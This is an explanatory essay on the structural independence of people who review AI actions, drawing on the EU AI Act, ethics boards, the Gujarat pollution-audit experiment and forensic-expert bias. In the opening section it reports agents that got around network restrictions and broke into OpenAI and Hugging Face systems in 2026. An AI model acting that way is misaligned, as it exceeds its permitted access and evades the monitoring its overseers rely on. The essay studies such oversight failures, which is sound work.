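# The independence of people who oversee AI actions

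## Who reviews AI actions and what independence means

Human oversight of AI means that a person, the reviewer, can approve, refuse or stop what an AI system does. The reviewer may be a benefits clerk looking at a computed score, an engineer who monitors software as it runs, or a member of the committee that decides whether a company releases a new model. Lawmakers and companies treat the reviewer as a safeguard, sometimes as the last one. But reviewers often work for someone who would prefer that they approve, and a right to refuse means little if their pay, job or workload depends on not using it. Structural independence is the freedom to refuse that comes from how the role is set up, as distinct from the personal courage of whoever holds it. It depends on who selects, pays, manages and can dismiss the reviewer, and on how much time the reviewer gets for each case.

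An incident at OpenAI in 2026 gives an idea of the decisions involved. Between May and July, AI agents (AI systems that take actions by themselves, such as running code, and do not only answer questions) got around network restrictions during the company's cybersecurity training and tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from a panel that the UN General Assembly established. Staff had seen warning signs, though. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, drew on OpenAI's technical report: an internal team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without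 permission, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call staff looked into the alert and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Engineers understood the wider significance of what they had seen in May only after an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*

Neither account reports that pay or pressure held the on-call staff back. The simpler explanation is that they did not understand what they were looking at. Independence does not solve that problem, because an independent reviewer who misreads the evidence will also approve the action. Still, anyone who had understood in June would have had to halt colleagues' work on the basis of a suspicion. An organisation can have what Rosenbacke and colleagues call technical control, meaning that someone can monitor and stop the system, without institutional control,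 meaning that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it.

### Four kinds of reviewer

The most familiar reviewer is the clerk or clinician who confirms an AI recommendation about one person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a Polish example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from higher up. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a patient's scan has the same kind of role but much more professional standing.

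A newer kind of reviewer approves or monitors the actions of an AI agent. Some agents pause and ask permission before they delete a file or send a message, while others run freely as a person watches logs and alerts. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff were reviewers of the second kind. Reviewers of agents judge a single action or a stream of actions, and their decisions often concern a technical event whose meaning is unclear at the time.

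Other reviewers sit on a company committee that decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for severe risks, gave part of this job to a Safety Advisory Group of its own staff. The group reviews a powerful model's test results and safeguards, then advises the company's leadership on whether to deploy it. Such a committee makes few but large decisions, and its members are close to the people whose work they judge.

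Outside evaluators belong to another organisation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, independently investigated the Hugging Face incident, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew on that investigation. Some evaluators now work inside AI companies, with access to internal systems. Of the four kinds of reviewer, outside evaluators are the freest to speak but generally have the least formal power. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that they can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

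These roles need different kinds of independence because they work on different timescales. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where a person corrects or stops a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, where a person monitors results over days or weeks and has the system retrained or redesigned. It adds a compliance layer for people who enforce regulations and contracts. The clerk and the agent monitor work in real time, while most release committees and outside evaluators review evidence in bulk. A daily quota can badly impair the clerk's judgement but would hardly affect a committee that meets twice a month. Owning shares in the company is a much greater threat to a committee member's independence.

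### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed attempt to require human oversight by law. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits (Annex III), and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices (Annex I).

Article 14 mainly places duties on the provider, the company that develops the system. Under the consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. They must also be able to decide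 not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work.

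Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

Neither duty applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed both. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, an annotated copy of the law, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Article 26 is in the same chapter of the Act and was postponed to the same dates.

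The two articles deal with the reviewer's power over the AI system and contain almost nothing on the employer's power over the reviewer. Article 14 secures the reviewer's ability to *override* the system, which means setting aside what it proposed or did. Neither article limits the power of a manager or board to *overrule* the reviewer, which means setting aside what the reviewer decided. Nor does either article fix the reporting line (the chain of managers who direct the reviewer, judge the work and set the pay) or protect a reviewer from dismissal after an unwelcome refusal. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), also interprets Article 14 as dealing with power over the system, and groups the provisions on automation bias, overriding and stopping under the overseer's "autonomy over the system".

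A regulator could read "authority" in Article 26(2) broadly enough to cover some workplace pressure. A job-centre adviser whose manager has banned overrides has no authority in any ordinary sense, so the regulator could reasonably find a breach. The text covers subtler pressure less well. An adviser who has full formal authority, but also a fixed-term contract and a manager who disapproves of slow case-handling, would probably satisfy both articles on paper.

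### Fitting intentions

The EDPS addresses part of this gap in a paper that expressly offers no legal interpretation. The paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier academic work by Sterz and colleagues. The operator needs a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, agency (a real ability to override the system when appropriate), and "fitting intentions". An operator with fitting intentions is committed to reducing the system's risks and considers everyone with a stake in the outcome, including the people the system makes decisions about.

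The paper's main example suggests that good oversight depends more on the incentives management sets than on reviewers' character. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against what welfare recipients had reported to find overpayments and demand repayment. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many passed them through without proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. According to the EDPS, these employees had the power to override the notices and understood enough to do so, and the failure came from the incentives management had given them. Replacing them with more conscientious people under the same targets might have helped a little, but changing the targets would probably have helped more.

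The paper therefore puts much of the burden on the organisation. It recommends stable contracts, fair wages and healthy working hours, and it holds that operators can exercise agency only if they do not fear explicit or implicit consequences for overriding the system. It also describes legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight as if overseers may be biased or self-interested. His measures include term limits or rotation for overseers and decisions made by several people together. This assumption is more useful than relying on fitting intentions when someone has to design a role before knowing who will fill it.

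### Why research ethics boards are useful evidence

AI oversight roles are too new to have much of a track record, so most of the evidence on structural independence has to come from older fields. One of the closest is the review of research on human beings. An institutional review board (IRB) is the US name for a committee that must approve such research before it starts; other countries call it a research ethics committee. Congress created the legal requirement in the National Research Act of 1974, as the GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) recounts, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men, many of them with syphilis, and did not offer the infected men penicillin after it had become the standard treatment. (The GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.)

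Federal regulations require a board to have at least five members of varied backgrounds. At least one must work mainly in a scientific field and at least one in a non-scientific field. At least one must have no other connection with the institution, either personally or through immediate family, so a university can fill four of five seats with its own employees. A member with a conflict of interest in a study, meaning a personal stake that could bias their judgement, may answer the board's questions about it but may not take part in the review. The regulations do not bar members from having ties to industry in general, and many have them.

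The record of research review boards is valuable here because they can block an action by refusing to approve it, and have held that power for half a century under a variety of arrangements. The GAO counted about 2,300 boards in the United States, run by some 1,800 organisations. Most are at universities, where colleagues review colleagues. Others belong to independent companies with no link to the institution doing the research, and some policymakers worry that the pursuit of revenue leads these boards to review more studies less carefully. Researchers can therefore compare reviewers who do the same legal job but are paid by different kinds of organisations.

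The largest limit of the comparison is the speed of the work. An IRB reads a written plan over weeks, can send questions back to the investigator, and decides before anything has happened. AI actions may number in the thousands. If an agent took 1,000 actions a day and a person spent one minute on each, the review would take almost 17 hours. Content moderators, who check what automated filters have flagged on social media, often get only seconds per item, according to the EDPS. IRBs are therefore a good comparison for the release committee, a fair one for the outside evaluator and a poor one for the clerk or the agent monitor. Case reviewers at health insurers are a better match for the last two.

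A second weakness is in the IRB record itself. The GAO found that the two federal agencies that oversee the boards have not assessed how well board reviews protect research subjects, partly because nobody has validated a measure for it. The evidence is therefore much more useful for judging how reviewers behave under a given arrangement than for judging how much harm they prevent.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

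Engineers who build safety-critical software, such as that used in spacecraft or nuclear plants, define independence more exactly. They often have a separate group check the software, a practice called independent verification and validation. Standard 1012 of the IEEE, an engineering standards body, defines independence in three parts.

Technical independence requires checkers who did not help develop the system and who form their own understanding of the problem, if possible with their own tools. Developers tend to miss the same problems when checking a system that they missed when building it. Managerial independence requires that the checkers answer to an organisation separate from the one that develops the system and runs the project. They choose which parts to examine, by what methods and on what schedule, and they can report their findings without the developers' approval. Financial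 independence requires that someone other than the developer control the checkers' budget, so that the developer cannot end an unwelcome inquiry by cutting its funding.

A reviewer can easily have one kind of independence without another. A safety researcher who had no role in training a model but reports to the executive in charge of launching it has technical but not managerial independence. An outside evaluator with its own staff and methods may depend on the company's fee, or may see only the systems and documents that the company selects. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that outsiders should take no money or orders from the company they check, even if they have a desk in its offices. For an insider who challenges a decision in advance, they ask that pay and promotion not depend on the decision going through.

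The software test needs some additions before it fits AI oversight. It was written for organisations with their own budgets and managers, but many AI reviewers are individuals in ordinary jobs. The threat to a clerk's independence may be a contract that could lapse or a queue that allows only 40 seconds per case, and none of the test's three parts deals directly with dismissal or workload.

### When a self-interested reviewer refuses

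A simple rule shows how these arrangements could change a decision. Take a reviewer who cares only about their own interests and has to approve or refuse one action. Let q be the chance that the action is bad, d the chance that someone later traces a bad approval back to the reviewer, D the reviewer's own loss if that happens, and C the reviewer's own cost of refusing: the argument with a manager, the missed target, the damaged prospects. Approval then carries an expected personal cost of q × d × D, while refusal costs C. The reviewer refuses when

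q × d × D > C

Suppose, purely for illustration, that q = 0.2, D = 100 and C = 5, with D and C in whatever unit measures the reviewer's welfare. If bad approvals come to light one time in ten (d = 0.1), the reviewer's expected loss from approving is 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2. That is less than 5, so the reviewer approves an action that has a one-in-five chance of being bad. If bad approvals come to light half the time (d = 0.5), the expected loss is 10 and the reviewer refuses. The reviewer's decision changes at d = 0.25. With d still at 0.1, the reviewer would also refuse if C, the loss from refusing, fell below 2.

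Rearranging the rule shows that the reviewer acts when their level of suspicion, q, exceeds C / (d × D). When d = 0.1, this threshold is 0.5, so the reviewer lets through every action that is more likely than not to be fine. When d = 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.1.

The rule leaves out harm to other people. The reviewer would give the same answer to an action that would cost a stranger a week's benefits and one that would cost a thousand people their savings, unless the larger harm also raises the chance of discovery or the reviewer's own penalty. Raising the penalty without limit wouldn't solve this either. With C at zero and any real chance of blame, a reviewer following the rule refuses whenever q is above zero, which is nearly always. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. A well-designed role would bring the reviewer's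 personal stakes closer to the real ones, which sometimes means making approval safer for the reviewer.

The background to this thinking is economic research on collusion between supervisors and the people they supervise, above all Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In Tirole's model, an owner hires a supervisor to observe a worker. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence that would cost the worker money, and can hide this evidence but cannot forge it, so the worker has a reason to buy the supervisor's silence with cash or favours. To prevent this, the owner must make honest reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as the worker would pay for concealment, which makes supervision more expensive.

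The owner in Tirole's model wants the truth, but an AI company or benefits office that employs a reviewer may want speed. The model fits AI review better if the public is treated as the owner, the company as the worker and the reviewer as the supervisor. The favour that keeps the reviewer silent can then be an ordinary salary rather than a bribe. When this pattern becomes established and a reviewing body comes to serve the interests of those it reviews, economists and political scientists call it capture.

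The rule leaves out duty. Many people refuse to approve things because approval would be wrong, even when refusing hurts them. One could add a term M for how much it would trouble the reviewer to have approved something bad, whether or not anyone found out, which makes the condition q × (d × D + M) > C. With M = 20 and d = 0.1, the left side rises from 2 to 6 and the reviewer refuses after all. Conscience can therefore partly make up for a low chance of detection, but an employer cannot easily measure M when hiring, and prolonged pressure may reduce it.

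The rule also leaves out bias the reviewer is unaware of, which is harder to correct. It assumes that the reviewer judges q correctly and then calculates, but someone who would prefer to approve may sincerely come to see less risk. If the true q is 0.2 but the reviewer perceives 0.08, then even at d = 0.5 the left side is only 4, and the reviewer approves in good faith. The EDPS cites experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre, with 1,400 professionals, on AI recommendations in hiring and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests before fairness, even when those interests were only implicit. The experiments do not establish whether they knew they were doing this. If they did not, a better chance of detection would change their behaviour less than the rule predicts, and choosing reviewers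 who have no stake in the outcome would matter more.

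## Who selects and pays the reviewer

A reviewer hired by the party under review has a stake in the outcome, because an unwelcome verdict can lose them the next contract. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed who chose and paid the auditors of some factories and left the others as they were.

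### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, a scheme set up by the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays a private audit firm. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. To limit the conflict of interest, the court required audit teams to have technical qualifications and be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years running, and allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

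Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements. A factory could shop around for an auditor who would promise a favourable report, so a reputation for leniency won business, and an honest auditor was more expensive and less useful to the client. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it gave them only a cursory look.

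The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked about half at random for a reformed system and randomly assigned each of these an auditor it had to use. They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study. This covered the work with a small profit, and in the first year it did not depend on what the auditor reported. Staff from independent engineering colleges then re-measured a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. These colleges never audited this class of factory, so they were not competing for the same clients.

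In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

In the rule q × d × D > C, random assignment and the fixed fee lower C, the cost of refusing. Re-measurement raises d, the chance of detection, and paying reviewers for accuracy raises D, the loss that follows detection.

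### What happened to the readings and the pollution

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at factories under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. For particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, and 73% as only just within it, at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found 59% of factories over the limit and only 19% in that band.

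Chance differences between measurements taken days apart would not explain why so many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Some auditors therefore seem to have written down a passing figure because that was cheaper than measuring, rather than adjusting a true figure in the client's favour.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system were 29 percentage points more likely than the colleges to report a reading within the limit. The reform cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of particulate readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

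In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself over the two years and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a factory in the reformed system. The result therefore cannot be due to more honest firms volunteering for the reform. A firm could have sent its more careful staff to the reformed factories, but that too would be a response to the incentives. This is strong evidence that the set-up of a role can change what a reviewer reports, whatever the reviewer's character.

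Factories in the reformed system also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the ordinary system, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The fall was mainly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

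The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. When it acted on readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit. Factories cleaned up where a truthful report was likely to hurt them. An honest AI auditor would presumably also change a company's conduct only where someone was prepared to act on the findings.

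### Which of the changes did the work

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced the changes together and had too few factories to test each one separately. The evidence that the whole package made reports more truthful and lowered pollution is stronger than the evidence for any single part.

Reports were already more truthful in the first year, before accuracy pay began. Accuracy pay seems to have helped further, because reported pollution at factories in the reformed system had been falling gradually, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as it was introduced. But all the auditors in that system got the new pay terms at the same time, so anything else that changed for them at the start of 2010 could have caused the jump. Tentative evidence suggests that re-measurement helps too. Under the ordinary system, audit firms reported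 more accurately after the colleges had recently checked one of their clients, perhaps because they realised they could be checked again.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If the regulator raised auditors' pay and checked nothing, auditors could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. If it re-measured but still let factories choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business. If it assigned auditors at random but left the fee at the market price, auditors could not afford to take the measurements. This is economic reasoning, not an experimental result, but it is persuasive, and it is a reason to worry about copying only the cheapest part. The experiment did not estimate the effect of paying auditors a flat fee while letting companies choose them.

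The reform cost roughly $1,300 per factory, and the researchers very tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. They followed the reform for only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

The same problem occurs outside Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite a study in which the economists Strobl and Xia compared two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

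### Experts who know which side hired them

An auditor who invents a reading presumably knows it, but many reviewers are trying to be accurate, and it is less obvious that who hires them should affect their judgments. Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists are a good test of whether it does, because their professional ethics require them to be objective whichever side in a court case hires them.

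Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic experts to review the same offenders' files. The researchers led some to believe that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert scored four real cases on two standard instruments for judging how dangerous an offender is. The researchers had recruited experienced practitioners from several US states by offering them a two-day workshop on the tests used to evaluate sexually violent offenders if they agreed to do some paid consulting in return, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

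Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert's score above about 80% of the defence experts' scores if the scores follow a bell curve. The bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two instruments, according to the association's *Predicting Sexual Crime*.

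The scores alone cannot rule out that some experts deliberately shaded their judgements to please whoever hired them, in the hope of more work. The larger gap on the subjective instrument is consistent with both unconscious bias and deliberate shading, which is safer where nobody can prove a score wrong. Daniel Murrie thinks most evaluators do not notice their own bias. "Nobody thinks they're the hired gun, right?" he told Pacific Standard, in *Bias in the Court*. If he is right, stiffer penalties would do little to correct the bias.

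The experiment probably understates the problem in real courts in one respect, because the researchers decided which side each expert worked for. A real lawyer can pick an expert already known for scoring offenders high or low, and the expert's allegiance to the side that hired them then adds to the effect of that choice.

### Shopping for a lenient reviewer

A client who is free to choose another reviewer after a refusal is more likely to get a dangerous product approved. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of refusing such a product. If someone else assigns the reviewer and the verdict is final, the product has a 20% chance of approval. If the client can take a refused product to another reviewer, and the verdicts are independent, the chance of approval within n attempts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 49% for three attempts.

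This exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a product with an obvious flaw will tend to fail with every reviewer. But a client who knows the reviewers' reputations can simply go straight to the most lenient one. Then nobody refuses, and an outsider who looks for signs of shopping finds none. The ordinary system in Gujarat worked roughly this way. A reviewer's high approval rate could therefore reflect good products, lax review or clients who chose their reviewer well.

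### Ethics boards that sell their reviews

Institutional review boards (IRBs) are an example of paid review that has become a large industry. A drug company can often pay an independent board, outside any research institution, to review its trial. The Government Accountability Office found that these boards reviewed 25% of US investigational drug research in 2012 and 48% in 2021, when they overtook university boards for the first time. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cautioned that the pandemic had restricted research at universities and hospitals and may have affected the figures for 2020 and 2021. Arnold Ventures (2026), a policy funder, still relied on these figures in a July brief.

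The number of independent boards fell while their share grew. In April 2021 the federal registry listed 31 organisations that ran them, and the GAO estimated that only 19 were still doing so by the time of its review. The decline was partly due to private equity firms, which buy companies, expand them, often through mergers, and sell them at a profit. Two private equity-backed companies, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of the independent boards' drug research in 2021, which was roughly 44% of all the research in the data.

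Factors other than lenient reviews can explain this growth. Drug companies were paying for more trials, and federal agencies increasingly wanted one board to review a study that runs at many sites, which independent boards had the staff and experience to do. Independent boards were also much faster. In the GAO's small sample, two independent boards reported taking about three weeks from submission to final approval, and two boards at research institutions reported about 18 weeks. Some of the delay at those institutions has little to do with rigour, because board members are mostly unpaid volunteers with other jobs and the boards meet less often. University boards may also spend time trying to improve a study's design in addition to checking whether it is safe.

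Independent boards know that selling reviews creates a conflict of interest, and many try to separate their business operations from their review decisions. Five of the six boards in the GAO's sample bar people on the business side from sitting on the board. Some forbid members to own shares in the company, or restrict what they can learn about its finances. Federal rules require none of this, and some experts the GAO interviewed said there was no good evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions.

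### Speed targets and bundled services

*How Private Equity Oversees the Ethics of Drug Research*, a New York Times investigation by Bogdanich, Kessler and Singer-Vine (2025) republished by Swissinfo, reports that the parent company of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic, bought a stake in WCG in late 2019. Two of the parent's officials later joined WCG's corporate board. WCG reviewed 17 of Novo's trials between 2012 and the investment, and at least 46 in the roughly six years afterwards.

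Novo was testing Ozempic's main ingredient against several new diseases during those years, so some of the increase may reflect more trials. The numbers also don't measure how strict the reviews were, and the reviews remain confidential. Still, Novo was choosing a reviewer that its own parent company partly owned. Novo said it expects all its partners, including WCG, to meet strict regulatory and ethical standards. WCG declined to discuss clients, but in a 2021 filing with the US securities regulator it denied having a conflict of interest and described its commercial interests as separate from its ethics reviews.

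The same filing warned investors that regulators might disagree, because WCG sells much more than reviews. It has bought 31 companies that do work such as recruiting volunteers, planning studies and training investigators, and it now earns more from helping drug companies run trials than from reviewing them. A company that sells these other services can lose more money by refusing to approve a client's study. Suppose a client pays $100,000 a year for ethics reviews and $400,000 for other services (these figures are invented). If the client leaves over one refusal, the company loses $500,000 a year, five times what a firm that sold it only the reviews would lose. The executives who run the company see these sums, though individual board members may never see them.

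Advarra's ownership raises a similar question. The investment firm Blackstone and another fund together took a majority stake in Advarra. Bogdanich and colleagues found that Advarra had reviewed trials of at least ten drugs in the portfolio of another Blackstone company. Blackstone replied that it does not make operational decisions for the drug companies, and Advarra said that Blackstone "has never attempted to influence the review of a clinical trial."

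Four former Advarra employees described pressure to process consent forms, which tell volunteers about a trial's risks, faster. Three of them described quotas. One, a former editor of these forms, said that falling short brought a warning and that exceeding a certain number could earn a bonus. Advarra denied that it set quotas or paid bonuses for volume or speed. At least two of the four edited consent forms, which is different from voting on a trial, so their accounts are better evidence about pressure on a board's support staff than about how its members decide.

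An owner can also change who the reviewers are. According to John Ennever, a former vice president of the review board company Western, a private equity firm bought Western in 2012, laid off 30% of the workforce and replaced outside board members with Western's own employees. The firm declined to comment. If his account is right, the owner replaced reviewers who didn't rely on the company for their living with reviewers who did.

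### Do paid boards do worse?

Critics of for-profit research ethics boards argued in Emanuel, Lemmens and Elliot's *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (2006) that such boards earn their income from clients with a direct financial interest in approval. Lestou, Ondrusek and Blajchman replied on behalf of a Canadian for-profit board in *Research Ethics Boards* (2006). The board's owners had no vote, and its members were outside consultants. The company paid them for their time but gave them no share of its profits.

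The members' pay for a review does not depend on the verdict, which is a real protection and resembles the fixed fee in Gujarat. But the Gujarat reform also took the choice of auditor away from the factory. In the Canadian arrangement, the client can presumably still take its next study elsewhere, and a company that notices which consultants drive clients away could stop calling on them, so the members' future work might depend on their verdicts.

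Holly Fernandez Lynch, a lawyer and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Stephen Rosenfeld made a more balanced case in a 2020 article. Rosenfeld had run Western for two years under an earlier private equity owner, who then asked him to leave, so he knew the business and may have had reason to dislike it. According to a summary by Penn Medicine, the university's health system, they argue that boards of every kind face pressure to move quickly, and that neither the university model nor the for-profit model is perfect. They see particular dangers in private equity, whose investors want rapid returns. But it is "hard to say" whether it is a problem that for-profit boards review so much research, because the usual measures of quality, such as accreditation, legal compliance and turnaround time, may not reflect ethical quality at all.

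Universities have their own interests. They earn money from research, sometimes invest in the companies that sponsor it, and may profit from drugs that their staff invent. A professor on a university review board may also have to vote on a colleague's project. Replacing a commercial board with a university one would exchange a client's influence for an employer's, and nobody has shown which is worse.

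Shamoo and Woeckner (2006), in a letter also titled *Research Ethics Boards*, complained that there were no data on the quality of either kind of board, and the GAO found in 2023 that validated measures were still missing. The industry is partly to blame. When the bioethicist Robert Klitzman set out to study how boards make decisions, none of the large for-profit boards agreed to take part, he told Relias Media in *More Research Needed Into How IRBs Operate and Make Decisions*. Because they declined to be studied, the absence of studies against them is weak evidence in their favor.

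Individual disasters do not settle the matter either. Advarra approved a drug trial whose protocol withheld from 274 volunteers test results showing that they were genetically predisposed to brain injury from the drug. Two of these volunteers died, and more than 100 others had brain bleeding or swelling. Advarra replied that ethics panels outside the United States had approved the same protocol. If so, the case may be better evidence about ethics review in general than about boards that charge for it. An undercover GAO test, in which one of three independent boards approved a fictitious device, is also limited because it included no university boards for comparison.

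Politicians have sometimes claimed more than this evidence supports. In *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), published by her office, Senator Elizabeth Warren said the GAO had found that private equity creates panels "beholden to their clients". The GAO had reported this as the view of some people it interviewed, while others told it that boards backed by private equity had well-trained and well-resourced staff.

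The suspicion of paid boards is reasonable but unproven. Client-paid review failed very badly in Gujarat, and an ethics board that sells reviews has similar incentives. But Gujarat's auditors sold cheap reports that the regulator barely used, while a large review company has a valuable reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that large firms in a concentrated market have better reasons to protect quality, but say that in the United States this has not been enough without regulatory oversight.

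Fernandez Lynch and Rosenfeld propose independent non-profit boards, separate from research institutions, with professional members and no investors. This would remove the owners' demand for profit, but a non-profit board that depends on fees still needs repeat clients. A later article by Rosenfeld and Jonathan Green, which the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences describes in *A proposal regarding IRBs*, argues for public funding as well. Public funding would do more to solve the problem, provided that researchers cannot choose among the publicly funded boards.

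### Hiring an AI auditor, or picking who approves a release

A company that commissions an audit of its own AI system is like a factory under Gujarat's ordinary rules. It selects the auditor, pays the fee and can hire a different auditor next year. Auditors can work out what brings repeat business even if the company never asks for leniency or wants it. If the Gujarat package were applied to AI audits, someone outside the company would assign the auditor, the auditor would receive a fixed fee, perhaps from a fund that several companies pay into, and a separate team would repeat a sample of the tests.

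The package would probably work less well for AI because repeating a test can't check all of an auditor's conclusions. A second team can remeasure pollution, and it can rerun a test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack, which would catch an auditor who invented results. But deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable takes judgement, and is closer to scoring the subjective instrument on which the forensic experts showed the most bias. Rerunning the test does little to correct an auditor who interprets honest results too leniently, so it matters more here who chose the auditor.

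Auditors also need time to learn an AI system, and randomly assigning a new auditor every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such settings, as when a financial auditor has to learn a client's books. A three-year term that the company cannot cut short would keep most of the benefit of random assignment, as long as the company does not also decide whether to renew the term. If it does, the auditor may become more lenient in the third year.

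A company can also seek out a lenient reviewer on a smaller scale, by choosing which employee approves a release, and this is harder to see from outside. A manager who knows the staff will have a good idea who tends to raise objections and who tends to trust the team, and can choose someone from the second group without pressuring anyone or leaving a refusal on file. The company could instead draw the approver by lot from a standing list of qualified people and require a written reason for any substitution, but this would achieve little if the same manager compiled the list. Even a fair draw would only stop the manager from choosing a lenient approver, because every candidate would still be on the company's payroll and share an interest in a successful launch.

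The forensic experiment also suggests that companies should consider whom the approver feels they are working for. An engineer assigned by the launch team may judge the same test results more leniently than one assigned by the board of directors. This is an extrapolation from psychologists in court cases, and the effect could be weaker or stronger inside a company. A company could test for it fairly cheaply by having two people review the same releases separately, one chosen by the launch team and one by someone with no stake in the launch date. If the launch team's reviewer were consistently more lenient, the company would have good reason to have someone else choose the reviewer.

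## Reviewers' own ties to those they review

Even if a disinterested outsider chooses who approves a company's release, that reviewer may own shares in the company, earn consulting fees or be friends with the people whose project they judge. Researchers have studied such ties closely on the ethics boards (IRBs) of US medical schools and teaching hospitals, where about a third of members have financial relationships with industry.

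### Three surveys of ethics boards

In 2005 Eric Campbell, a health policy researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, and his colleagues sent an anonymous survey to 893 board members at 100 institutions. They received 574 replies (64%), and 36% of respondents had at least one financial relationship with a company in the previous year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial ties found among clinical trials*.

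Only 78 IRB members, about 15% of those who replied, said that in the past year they had been on a board that received a study from a company they had ties to or from one of its competitors, Imaging Technology News reported. Federal rules bar members with a conflict of interest from taking part, but 19.4% of them said they always voted and only 64.5% said they never did, according to Relias Media's *Many IRBs may not know member interest conflicts*. If these percentages refer to the same 78 people, about 28 of them, or roughly one in twenty of all respondents, had voted despite a conflict. Harvard Gazette's *Policies regarding IRB members' industry contacts often lacking* (2009) reports that a third of all respondents had done so, but the figure was a third of those who had a conflict.

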